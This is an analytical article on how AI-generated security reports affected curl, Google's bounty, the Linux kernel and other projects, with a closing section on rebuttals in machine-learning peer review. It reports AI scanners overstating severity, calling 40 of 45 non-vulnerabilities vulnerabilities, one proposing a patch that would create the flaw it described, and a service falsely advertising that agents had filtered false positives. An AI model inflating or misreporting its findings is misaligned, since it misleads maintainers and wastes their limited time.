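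Stenberg often recognises machine-written reports by their style. They are too polite and too long, their English is perfect, their titles use capital letters throughout, and their paragraphs break into bullet points. But in 2024 he was unwilling to reject a report because it showed signs of AI, because many reporters are not fluent in English and use the same tools to translate or polish a genuine finding. The team still had to check whether the flaw existed.

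### Why the confirmed rate fell

Stenberg has offered several explanations for the decline. The rewards tempted people to submit anything that might pay. AI made reports almost effortless to produce, even for people who believed they were helping. Reports that seemed to be written by people were also worse than before. People may also have already found the easy flaws during the bounty's first five years.

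His totals allow a rough test of the last explanation. From April 2019 to the end of 2023, curl received an average of 1.7 reports a week and confirmed a vulnerability about every four weeks. In the first half of 2025, it received about two reports a week, an increase of less than a fifth, but confirmed a vulnerability only about every ten weeks. The share of reports confirmed therefore fell at first mainly because reporters found fewer real flaws, which is consistent with the easy ones having gone. However, curl confirmed only about three reports in that half-year, so chance could explain much of the difference.

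The large rise in volume came afterwards. In *The pressure*, Stenberg writes that curl was receiving more than one report a day in 2026, twice the rate of 2025. That implies an average of at least 3.5 reports a week across 2025, and about five a week in the second half if the first half averaged two. Between mid-July 2025 and the end of the bounty, curl confirmed only six more vulnerabilities.

The bounty had also left some of curl's flaws undiscovered. In 2026, reporters with better AI tools found vulnerabilities at a record pace, so those reporting in 2025 had at most run out of flaws they could find.

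The reports that Stenberg could identify as AI slop account for only a small part of the decline. If they had made up a fifth of submissions and the rest had been as good as before, the confirmed rate would have dropped from 15% to 12%. It dropped to 5%, so only about 6% of the other reports were valid. Stenberg calls the poor ones among these "human slop" and suspects that AI misled many of their senders too, but that they hid it better. He may well be right, since people had stopped admitting to AI use on the submission form. But curl cannot count concealed AI use, so its figures do not separate careless reporters from those a chatbot misled.

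HackerOne gave Stenberg a comparison of curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties on its platform. Reports to curl rose sharply over the four quarters before its announcement. Programmes such as those of the programming language Ruby, the JavaScript system Node.js and the web framework Rails saw no meaningful increase, and most stayed flat or declined slightly. People reporting to these projects had access to the same chatbots, so bounties and AI tools together were not enough to cause a sharp increase.

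Stenberg leaves open what about curl attracted the extra reports. Its fame is an obvious possible reason. Another is that curl is written in C, a language that lets a program write outside the memory set aside for it. A model can write a plausible warning about almost any C code that copies text, and the many memory errors on Stenberg's list fit this explanation. But Ruby's main interpreter is also written in C, and Ruby's bounty had no similar rise.

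Stenberg published the comparison as a chart of report volumes, without the share of reports that each programme accepted, so Ruby or Node.js could have received a steady number of reports while more of them were false. HackerOne also chose the comparison group, and it had some interest in showing that curl's trouble was unusual because it was about to lose a well-known client.

Projects that pay no bounties can have the same problem. At FOSDEM, an audience member told Stenberg that their project had never had a bounty but had seen such reports increase by 600%. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed project, with no starting number, but it fits Stenberg's remark that many reporters think they are helping. The rewards probably made curl a more attractive target, but they don't explain the poor reports sent to projects that never had a bounty.

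### Google's freeze

On 1 October 2026, eight months after curl ended its bug bounty, Google stopped accepting bounty reports of vulnerabilities in the open-source software it publishes, such as the programming language Go and the web framework Angular. It had paid outside researchers for finding such flaws since August 2022. Google attributed the change to "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", as quoted in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). The company still accepts reports about its supply chain, meaning the way it builds and distributes the software, and will still judge reports that arrived before the change. It has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

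The company had already complained in March of a "massive surge in AI-generated reports". *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) says that some of these reports contained invented explanations of how an attacker could trigger the flaw. Others identified real coding errors, but in code that the program never runs or where the error hardly affected security. To reject such a claim, engineers had to work out how the program used the code.

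According to Rudra (2026), in *Google Has Shut Down Part of its Open Source Bounty Program*, Google tightened its rules before it stopped accepting reports. In March it began requiring stronger proof of memory errors in its two most important groups of projects. Reporters had to reproduce the error with an existing test in OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs unusual inputs to make them fail, or point to a fix the project's maintainers had already accepted. In April Google stopped paying for vulnerabilities in the software of its less important projects. Six months later it froze the whole category.

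Google has not published the number of reports or the share that were valid, so nobody outside the company can check its phrase "vast majority". Its decision to close the category is stronger evidence, because closing it also discouraged researchers with real findings, and a company with far more engineers than curl would be unlikely to do that over a minor nuisance. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) quotes Stenberg as saying by April 2026 that curl had stopped receiving AI slop security reports, but Google was still receiving enough invalid reports in October to close the category.

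A bounty can also close because researchers find too many real flaws. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, paused its payments in 2026. HackerOne said that AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. The pause left Node.js without the money for its rewards, although HackerOne's earlier comparison had shown no surge in reports to Node.js.

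### Counts, estimates and complaints

In October 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports many large open-source projects, published *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Sam Boysel and Anni Lai's report on a survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. The questions were about pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, rather than security reports. Among maintainers, 59% said they were receiving more contributions since generative AI became common. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the figure was 69%. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were AI slop, or 31% in the large projects.

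Among maintainers of large projects, 64% said that AI-assisted contributions had made reviews longer, and 63% named burnout as a concern, slightly more than the 60% who named the quality of contributions. In a companion article, *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, Carter, the Foundation's head of research, says that reviewers increasingly see submissions that look clean at first glance but lack proper testing or do not fit the software's design. Stenberg had made much the same complaint about security reports.

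The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks. Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that it is an average of 111 respondents' estimates and that nobody counted the pull requests. The Foundation recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media and through partners, including the software company Red Hat, which sponsored the study. Maintainers with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer, and each respondent decided what to call slop. Yet the Foundation says without qualification on its page for the report that one in four incoming pull requests is slop.

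About six in ten contributors said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it. This is more favorable than the maintainers' account but doesn't necessarily contradict it, because a few careless contributors can send a large share of the pull requests.

The estimate also has little bearing on vulnerability reports, as curl's experience shows. When curl closed its bounty, it had no comparable trouble with pull requests. About 200 automated jobs build and test each proposed change, and maintainers don't need to look at it until it passes. A security report about a function that doesn't exist gives those jobs nothing to test, so a person has to read it.

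Companies that run bounty platforms can measure validity better because they handle reports for many clients. Bugcrowd said that its submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026, and that most of the reports were false or of low quality. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* gives no exact share. A decade earlier, about a third of the reports to Bugcrowd's public programmes were invalid. This suggests that the quality of reports has fallen, but the two figures may not use the same definition. The 2026 figure is also a poor guide to a normal year because it covers only three weeks during a surge.

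These companies also sell help with sorting reports, so they profit if clients believe that the excess of reports is serious and that a platform can control it. In *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (Help Net Security, 2026), HackerOne said it was helping programmes filter out noise early. When curl left, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins argued that there are ways to limit AI-generated reports without ending a bounty, though he conceded that open-source projects may find them harder to use. This doesn't make the platforms' figures false, but a client would need the number of reports and the share accepted to judge those figures.

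Other maintainers have described the problem without measuring it. Stefan Prodan, a core maintainer of the deployment tool Flux CD, compared AI slop to an attack that knocks a website offline by flooding it with traffic (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). Willy Tarreau, who leads the development of the network software HAProxy, recalled security reports rising from two or three a week to probably ten, with AI slop making up the whole increase (quoted in Willison, 2026). If he remembers correctly, at least seven reports in ten were slop. Stenberg's figure for mid-2025 was two in ten, but he counted only reports he could recognise as AI-made, and he considered many of the others just as bad.

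## What happened when the reports became accurate

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and left HackerOne at the same time. It tried taking reports on GitHub, found that GitHub wasn't good enough for the purpose, and returned to HackerOne in March. From then on, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, false reports were no longer a problem. The team confirmed 15–16% of reports as vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before AI-written reports became common, and more of the others exposed ordinary bugs.

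The number of reports also rose. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure* Stenberg writes that he was spending almost all his days on them. He had long worked about 50 hours a week and was now working more, and his wife raised concerns about his hours for the first time. He had complained about false reports for two years, but he describes the strain of the accurate ones as something the project had never experienced.

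### Why accurate reports take longer

The team is finished with a false report once someone finds the error in it, but with an accurate one it still has to decide whether the flaw endangers anyone and how badly, fix it, and often write an advisory. According to Stenberg's October slides, this takes "hours to days per issue", and the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed a flaw. Most of the time probably goes into judging the flaw and explaining that judgment to users.

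Even the person who knows the code best can find it hard to decide whether a bug is a security vulnerability. In the second week of April, curl received seven reports and confirmed one, as Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. Several of the others were ordinary bugs or unclear documentation. The following Friday he confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the coming release, then changed his mind and called it "just a bug", according to *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, though nobody disputed that the fault existed.

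When reports become more accurate, a team can spend less time on each vulnerability but more time overall. For a rough estimate, suppose again that the team needs 10.5 person-hours to confirm a real vulnerability and half an hour to dismiss any other report. In the first half of 2025, with two reports a week and 5% confirmed, judging would have taken two person-hours a week, or 20 per vulnerability. With seven reports a week and 15% confirmed, it would take about 13 person-hours per vulnerability, but 14 a week.

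That total is probably too low, because it assumes the team can dismiss an ordinary bug in half an hour. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026 described ordinary bugs. If deciding that a real bug is harmless takes as long as confirming a vulnerability, the weekly total rises to 44 person-hours, more than a full-time job. None of these figures includes time spent on repairs.

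By November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, Stenberg reports. It had confirmed 87 in the almost seven years of the bounty.

### Forty-five claims in one email

OSS Scanner is an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. Max Dymond, a curl maintainer, enrolled the project at the end of October 2026. Early on 5 November, an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, of which the scanner had rated one as medium severity and 44 as low. The scanner also sent 23 findings that it classed as ordinary bugs, which the team had not yet examined when Stenberg described the results.

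Each claim came with its own report and reproducer, and many came with a proposed patch. Stenberg entered them into curl's public issue tracker over several days so that his colleagues would not have to face them all at once. The team reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

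The scanner's precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as valid and 91% if any real fault does. Developers who want to improve their code may prefer the second figure, but the email called all 45 findings vulnerabilities, and 40 of those claims were wrong. The scanner left 36 ordinary bugs out of the category it had for them. Only four of the 45 claims had the right severity rating, because the curl team confirmed five vulnerabilities and lowered the rating of one, the scanner's only medium finding.

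The review time per valid report also depends on what counts as valid. At 1.75 person-hours per verdict, the lower estimate from 2025, judging the whole batch would take about 79 person-hours, or 16 for each vulnerability but only two for each real fault. However, the faults were mostly theoretical. Users usually report a bug because curl did something they didn't want, but nobody seems to have run into most of these. A developer might not have spent even two hours on such a bug if it hadn't been labeled a "vulnerability", which put it ahead of other work.

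In the completely wrong claim, an AI model proposed replacing curl's correct method with an inferior one, which would have created the vulnerability that the report described. If a maintainer had accepted the claim, it would have done far more harm than wasting a few hours on an unnecessary patch.

Some of the other proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through an overly long report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real faults were still unfixed when Stenberg published the results. He thought the reports were high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Because the findings were so minor, he said curl might reconsider taking part if later batches were similar.

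These results look better than those of the Mythos scan in May, which made five claims, with a precision of 20% by the strict standard and 40% by the loose one. Five claims are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that the newer scanner was much better at finding real faults and no better at identifying which of them were security problems.

### A higher threshold for "low"

The 11% is hard to compare with the 15–16% of the spring, because curl had become stricter. The project had decided to gradually raise the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, so an unlikely problem that it might once have accepted now counted as an ordinary bug. If two more of the 45 findings had passed, the confirmed rate would have been 15.6%, so the difference may come entirely from the new threshold, or from chance.

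Stenberg had explained the reason in October. AI models were combining curl's many options in sequences that hardly any application would use, and reporters then treated each small surprise as a vulnerability. Some of these sequences failed every time, so a programmer who tried one would notice at once, and giving the problem a CVE number would protect nobody. The project discussed dismissing every low-severity report but decided against it, because reporters could appeal and get a CVE number anyway.

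A higher threshold means the team writes fewer advisories, but it doesn't reduce judging much, because someone still has to understand a claim before deciding that it falls below the threshold. The bug usually still needs a fix, too. The higher threshold also makes the confirmed rate a worse measure of the critics, because the rate can now fall without any change in the reports.

### The flaw worth finding

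On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic had used the same scanner to find and report one of curl's worst flaws in years, a fault in how curl handles uploads over HTTP/2. curl's team confirmed it within hours.

libcurl keeps a record in memory for each transfer. A malicious server could pause an upload, send part of a reply and cancel the transfer while leaving the connection open. libcurl then kept a pointer to the transfer's record even after the application had released that memory. When the application shut down the rest of libcurl, the library could store data from the server in the same place. It might then call a function whose address the server had just overwritten, and so run the attacker's code.

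An attack would be difficult. The victim would have to upload about 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, the program's memory would have to be arranged in a particular way, and the attacker would have room for only about 23 bytes of code. Stenberg expected most attempts to do no more than crash the program. The team rated the flaw high rather than critical, but it was only the third flaw rated high since 2021. The team moved the next release forward by two weeks and published the fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21 less severe vulnerabilities.

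If a project stopped reading this scanner's reports because only 11% of the November batch were vulnerabilities, it could miss the next such flaw. In the break-even rule, *B* can be so large for a severe flaw that, at least for curl's users, finding it is worth judging dozens of trivial claims. But Tong sent the September flaw as a single report, with an environment in which anyone could reproduce the attack, while the November findings came in bulk. Nobody has published how many other findings Anthropic had in September, or whether a person checked the 45 before the email went out. Someone at Anthropic may therefore have done work in September that curl's maintainers had to do in November.

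The quick verdict on the HTTP/2 flaw is also an exception to the rule that better reports take longer to judge. The flaw had serious consequences, and the reproducer demonstrated them. Reviewers have much more to argue about when a fault is minor and occurs only in unlikely circumstances, and according to the October slides, new findings tend to be less serious.

### 120,918 bug reports

Liu and colleagues studied bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026 for the Linux kernel and 100 projects drawn at random from 376 popular and active GitHub repositories. They used public sources, so the study leaves out reports sent privately to security teams.

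The language models that labelled the reports identified AI involvement from what people had written in the reports and the discussions that followed. They labelled a bug AI-discovered if an AI had found it first, and AI-assisted if a person had found it and then used AI to diagnose, reproduce or describe it. A third label covered reports that maintainers suspected were machine-written. All other reports went into the comparison group, including those whose senders had used AI without mentioning it.

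The study found 3,000 AI-involved reports, 2.5% of the total. Their share grew from 0.7% in 2024 to 11.1% in September 2026. These are minimum figures. Stenberg wrote in October that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports curl had received in the preceding months. If reporters elsewhere often hid their use of AI, the comparison group contains many AI-involved reports, and the measured differences between the groups are probably too small.

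| AI's role | Reports | Valid | Invalid | No clear verdict | Valid share of decided reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovered the bug | 396 | 26% | 12% | 62% | 68% |
| Assisted the reporter | 2,508 | 32% | 21% | 47% | 61% |
| Suspected | 96 | 23% | 36% | 41% | 39% |
| None known | 117,918 | 29% | 28% | 43% | 51% |

When Liu and colleagues compared AI-involved reports with other reports from the same project and quarter, the valid share of decided reports differed by only 0.4 percentage points. AI-involved reports seem better in the last column because more of them came from recent months and from particular projects.

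Among AI-involved reports with a clear verdict, the valid share rose by 4.9 percentage points per quarter, or almost 20 points a year, after adjustment for the project and AI's role. But the share without a clear verdict also grew, from 43% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. This weakens the evidence for improvement, because maintainers who are short of time may leave weak reports undecided, which would raise the valid share of the rest even if the reports were no better. For bugs that AI discovered, between 26% and 88% of reports could be valid, depending on how many of the undecided ones are valid.

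Liu and colleagues also looked for features that predicted a valid report among the 68,773 reports with a clear verdict. The strongest predictor was how the reporter found the bug. Maintainers accepted 79% of these reports when they came from reading the source code, compared with 45% when they came from ordinary use of the software. After adjustment, source-code review multiplied the odds of validity by 2.8, which would raise a 45% chance to about 70%. Fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual inputs to make it fail, had a similar effect. Automated tools that analyse code without running it made no clear difference.

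Among the uses of AI, diagnosing the problem was associated with about 40% higher odds, a smaller difference than for reproducing and testing the fault. Missing information was associated with lower odds, especially when the report didn't identify the affected part of the program. These associations don't prove that a reporter who starts using AI for diagnosis will send better reports, since more careful reporters may be the ones who use AI that way.

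Maintainers in the study rejected 23.53% of openly AI-generated reproducers but only 5.14% of the others. The sample included just 34 AI-generated reproducers, so their true rejection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 40%, but the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance. Maintainers also used 38% of the AI-generated reproducers and 27% of the others, though that difference could easily be due to chance. They rejected AI-written technical explanations and proposed fixes more than half the time, and rejected those not written by AI only about five percentage points less often.

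The data on maintainers' work support Stenberg's view that better reports can take more effort. Complete reports led to about 0.15 fewer requests for details per report than those that lacked important information, but to 0.29 more acts of checking and 0.21 more acts of repair. AI-assisted reports also received about half an action more than other reports from the same project and quarter. Maintainers took few actions on reports of AI-discovered bugs, probably out of neglect, since they replied to fewer than a fifth of them.

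Liu and colleagues then tried to produce better reports themselves, using fuzzing to find bugs. Before submitting 53 reports, they reran each reproducer and checked that they were using the software as its documentation allowed. Maintainers accepted 37 reports, or 70%, compared with 26% for AI-discovered bugs in general. They rejected two, and most of the other 14 had no clear verdict. Fuzzing and the checks may both have helped, but the trial cannot separate their effects.

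### The Linux kernel

Willy Tarreau is on the security team for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. He saw reports to the team's list rise to about ten a week and blamed the increase on AI slop. LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025) quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, another member of the team, who counted about one AI-hallucinated report a week. The two may have been describing different months, or Kroah-Hartman may have counted only reports of invented flaws.

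From the beginning of 2026, the list received five to ten reports a day. Tarreau says, in the comment that Willison quotes, that most were now correct and that the team had to bring in more maintainers. Kroah-Hartman dated the change to about February. He told Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AI bug reports went from junk to legit overnight*, that security teams across open source were seeing the same thing and that nobody knew why. Ending curl's bounty could not have improved the reports sent to Linux, so better tools, or more skilled people using them, probably explain much of the improvement at curl too.

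Kroah-Hartman told Vaughan-Nichols that the kernel could handle the increase because its team was large and widely distributed. According to his slides for *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, the kernel had 5,221 developers in 2025, whereas curl's security team had seven members. But two months after the interview, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, complained about the security list. Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable* that maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and directing people to fixes from weeks earlier.

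Duplicates increase when many people run similar tools on the same code. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* warns that flaws found with AI regularly reach the team from several researchers, often on the same day. If three people report one flaw, all three can be correct, but two add nothing and still need an answer. curl has the same problem, and its duplicates are now so detailed that Stenberg takes this as a sign of AI use.

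The kernel's guidelines also state that most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs that reporters have misclassified. This is compatible with Tarreau's remark that most reports are correct, since a report can describe a real bug but misclassify it, just as 11% and 91% can both describe the OSS Scanner batch. The guidelines add that poor AI-assisted reports sometimes force overloaded maintainers to ignore such reports, so false or useless reports had not disappeared.

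Kroah-Hartman also tested AI's judgement by asking a model for problems in the kernel. He received 60, each with a patch. About two thirds of the patches were right but needed tidying. The rest were wrong but pointed to real problems. In his August 2026 slides, *LLMs and the kernel security process*, he wrote that the best models were still wrong a quarter of the time. The slides also list funding for a full-time developer to help the security team.

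Even in such a large project, some decisions depend on very few people. On a Sunday in July, the kernel project released 432 CVEs at once. In *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) explained that the CVEs had waited weeks because he had fallen far behind in reviewing them after six weeks of conferences and holidays. Bringing in more maintainers to judge incoming reports had not removed the delay at this later step.

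By September the number of CVEs per kernel release had risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026). Most were minor, and many concerned old or obscure drivers, the parts of the kernel that operate particular devices. Maintainers had already removed a batch of old drivers and all support for ISDN, an older standard for digital telephone lines (TechSpot, 2026). Together, the removed code had contained dozens of CVEs. Deleting unused code means maintainers don't have to judge further claims about it.

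### Why other projects still receive junk

When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon in April, people from 27 other projects said they had seen the same improvement. One was Ruby, which had seen no surge during curl's worst period. He calls the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed nothing had less reason to answer. Yet Google froze its open-source bounty in October over invalid reports, and respondents to the Linux Foundation's survey estimated that a quarter of incoming pull requests were slop.

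Part of the disagreement may come from the definition of a valid report. Google had complained about both invented attacks and real coding errors that had almost no effect on security. A bounty programme that accepted only vulnerabilities would reject 89% of the OSS Scanner batch, although 91% of those claims identified a real fault. Google said the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, but many of those could have been accurate reports of unimportant faults. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing why Google rejected them.

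Google also still offered rewards, while curl had stopped. Ending the rewards may have driven away curl's least careful reporters just as better tools became available to the others. Because both changes happened within a few weeks, curl's figures cannot show how much each contributed.

Reporters also differ in the tools they use and how carefully they check the results. Liu and colleagues describe a January 2026 report to Browser-use, a project that lets AI models operate a web browser. An automated security service had produced ten findings and advertised that several AI agents had already reviewed them and removed false positives. According to one finding, an attacker controlled a web address, but that address was a fixed value in the program. About six weeks later, someone used Claude to find a reversed check in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The reporter described the faulty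 line in a few sentences and admitted they weren't an expert on the type of processor involved. A maintainer confirmed the error and promised a fix and a test.

In Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*, Torvalds says that floods of AI bug reports can burn out small teams and solo maintainers, especially when the sender never answers their questions. The maintainer must then find the missing details alone or leave a possibly correct report undecided.

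## Rebuttals in scientific peer review

curl's maintainers defend their own code and also give the verdict on each claim. A scientific conference separates these jobs. The authors answer the objections, the reviewers who raised them decide whether to change their minds, and an area chair, a senior researcher who oversees a group of papers, recommends acceptance or rejection.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers for its 2026 meeting (Kim, Deng and colleagues, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). Reviewers had four weeks to read their papers, write objections and score each paper from 1 to 6. ICML's instructions then allowed three messages of up to 5,000 characters each: the authors' rebuttal, the reviewer's follow-up and the authors' final reply. Discussion opened on 24 March, and reviewers had to acknowledge the rebuttal by 3 April, so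 authors who needed a new experiment had at most ten days to run it and write it up. Reviewers could then revise their scores, and had to explain whether the rebuttal had met their main concerns. The area chair's recommendation was due on 13 April, according to ICML's timetable for chairs.

### Who pays for an objection

A reviewer can write "the comparison omits strong baselines" in a few seconds. The authors then have to point to the comparison in the paper, argue that it is irrelevant, or run it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) expects them to do new work at this stage, and its 2027 rules raise the page limit from nine to ten during the discussion to make room for new results. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025) found that low-scoring and borderline papers were accepted more often when their authors replied faster and at greater length, which gives authors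 a reason to set other work aside to reply.

A reviewer who turns out to be wrong has to read the rebuttal and acknowledge it. Gao, Eger and colleagues (2019) remark in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* that a reviewer who holds out against better-informed colleagues "loses nothing". Conferences do have some penalties. ICLR (2026) says in its retrospective on that year's reviewing that it will stop inviting reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flag for poor reviews, but this is a weak penalty because it mostly relieves them of unpaid work. Reviewers have also already spent time reading the paper. ICML requires qualified authors to review, so many reviewers are authors too, and someone who raises a careless objection may also have to refute one.

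None of these studies timed the authors, so they can't be used to estimate how long it takes to answer a false objection. Word counts roughly show how the work is divided between authors and reviewers. At ICLR 2025, authors wrote an average of 807 words in answer to a review, and reviewers' replies averaged 110 words, according to the control group in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* by Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025). The weaknesses and questions sections of a review together averaged 250 to 305 words, depending on the paper's outcome, according to *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* by Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025). Authors wrote about three words for every word of objection. If they answered all four of their reviewers at that length, they wrote more than 3,200 words. These counts include answers to valid objections and leave out the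 experiments behind the answers.

Refuting an objection takes more words than conceding it. Gao and colleagues rated authors' answers to about 300 criticisms. Weak answers averaged 53 words and punctuation marks, and strong ones averaged 90. Most of the weak answers politely admitted the fault and promised vaguely to fix it, while the strong ones cited particular lines and figures and often disagreed with the reviewer.

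### More papers and more claims

ICLR 2026 drew 19,525 valid submissions and 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, or 4.2 reviews each. ICLR's submission policies for 2027 limited every author to 20 papers and newcomers to one, but the conference still grew. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) collected 40,559 papers from ICLR 2027 that had at least three reviews, compared with 19,461 from the year before. The average number of reviews for these papers fell from 3.9 to 3.1, which suggests that reviewers were becoming scarce.

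Such totals don't show that any particular reviewer had more to do. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) points out that a proper estimate would need data on assignments, reviewers' time and what they had to verify. As submissions grew, the average ICLR review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, according to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026).

Gusev used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to split reviews into separate claims, each naming one problem that needs one fix. Reviews at ICLR 2027 averaged 7.3 claims. Three reviews of the same paper contained about 22 claims, 19 of them distinct. The model divides criticism more finely than people do, so authors might count fewer, but they still have many points to answer in a few days.

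Area chairs have far more claims to judge. ICML 2026 had 1,728 area chairs, or one for every 14 papers. Gusev found 6.5 claims per review for accepted papers, which had almost four reviews each. At those rates, an area chair receives about 350 claims, along with the authors' answers, and cannot check them all against the papers.

Reviewers of the same paper increasingly raise the same objections. Gusev measured the overlap between two reviews by dividing the number of problems they share by the number in the review that lists fewer. The average rose from 12.0% at ICLR 2026 to 21.3% at ICLR 2027. Authors save some work when one answer serves two reviewers. But when two reviewers raise the same false objection, it looks independently confirmed to an area chair, even if both got it from similar AI models. Among reviews of the same paper, two that a detector had flagged as AI-written overlapped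 by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged ones. AI use probably explains only part of the increase, since overlap between unflagged reviews also rose.

### How often scores change

OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for peer review, overwrites the old score when a reviewer enters a new one. Kargaran and colleagues therefore saved the scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025 before and after the rebuttals, and compared them for 73,231 reviews. The table shows their results alongside those of Gao and colleagues for the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

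| Conference | Reviews | Score rose | Score fell | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6% | 6% | 87% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17% | 1% | 81% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23% | 1% | 75% |

The difference between the two conferences may come from their procedures, since ICLR publishes its discussions and lets them run for weeks. The ACL sample also covers only people who agreed to share their texts, who made up 85% of reviewers but 31% of authors. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023) reports that 18% of rebuttals at ICLR 2022 were followed by a higher score, close to the 2024 figure.

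A change in one reviewer's score can decide whether a paper is accepted. At ICLR 2025 the average score rose for half the papers, and 56% of these were accepted, compared with 8% of the papers whose average stayed the same. The most common score change was from 5 to 6, around the borderline. ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, so Kargaran and colleagues use ranking in the top 30% as a stand-in for acceptance, although acceptance also depends on the area chair. They calculate that nearly a fifth of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards.

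Authors and reviewers never fully discuss many objections. In 2025, authors answered 73% of reviews, and reviewers took part in the discussion of only 51%. The published figures imply that the score rose for 30% of the reviews that authors answered, and for 40% of those where the reviewer joined the discussion. Some of these reviewers may have replied only because they had already decided to raise the score.

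### What reviewers object to, and what predicts a change

Kargaran and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, label the strengths and weaknesses in the reviews of 4,000 papers. Two academics helped them refine the ten categories of weakness: novelty and contribution, motivation, methodology, experiments, results, data, writing, ethics and broader impact, related work, and fit with the conference. Objections about novelty were most strongly associated with a review's overall score, followed by objections about experiments. Reviewers typically complained that a paper overlapped with earlier work, compared its method with weak alternatives, used too few datasets, or didn't test what each part of the method contributed.

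The labels record what reviewers complained about, but nobody checked whether the complaints were right. Whether a paper needed another dataset or is original enough is a matter of judgement, and authors have no equivalent of a reproducer to settle it.

The researchers then used a statistical model to predict whether each reviewer would raise, lower or keep the score. The best predictor was the reviewer's own first score, with lower scores more likely to rise. The second best was the other reviewers' average score, and reviewers tended to move towards it when it was higher than their own. The authors' rebuttal strategy was a weaker predictor. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with raised scores, and generic or vague defences with unchanged ones. However, agreeing or disagreeing without any supporting argument, which probably refuted nothing, was associated with raised scores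 almost as strongly as giving evidence was.

The model predicted score increases only moderately well, and it included no measure of the papers' quality. A good paper may get higher scores from the other reviewers, allow its authors to write a better rebuttal and earn a higher final score, without any of these causing the others.

Gao and colleagues had reached a similar result with the ACL data. Their model relied mainly on the gap between a reviewer's score and those of the other reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.53 using only the reviewers' scores and 0.54 with features of the authors' answers added. The answers helped a little more for borderline papers. Gao and colleagues called the convergence of scores conformity bias and suggested hiding reviewers' scores from one another, so that only the authors' answers could sway them. But convergence isn't necessarily a bias,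 since a reviewer may follow a colleague who noticed something important.

### Scores as verdicts

A review makes about seven claims but has only one overall score, so when the score changes after a rebuttal, it is unclear which claim was responsible, if any. A raised score therefore doesn't establish that a particular objection was false, or an unchanged score that it was true.

A reviewer can raise a score even when every objection was correct, because the authors ran the missing experiment or the reviewer deferred to colleagues. Kargaran and colleagues report many increases within an hour of the reviews' release, when hardly any authors could have replied. If reviewers were withdrawing technical objections, they should also have changed their separate rating of the paper's soundness. Only 12% of those who raised the overall score in 2025 also changed the soundness rating, though others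 may not have bothered to update it.

Reviewers can also come under pressure. During the ICLR 2026 discussions, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of many authors and reviewers, and the organisers soon received reports of threats and attempted collusion. ICLR restored every score to its pre-rebuttal value, froze the discussions and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how each discussion would have ended. Much of the work caused by the incident therefore fell to the chairs, and the organisers gave them extra time for it.

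An unchanged score is also weak evidence that an objection was valid. The reviewer may have accepted the answer but still had several other complaints, or may never have read it. ICLR noted in its statement on the incident that area chairs often deal with papers whose reviewers don't respond in the discussion. ICLR's scale in 2024 and 2025 also had no 7, so a reviewer who came to think slightly better of a paper they had rated 6 had to either keep the 6 or raise it to 8.

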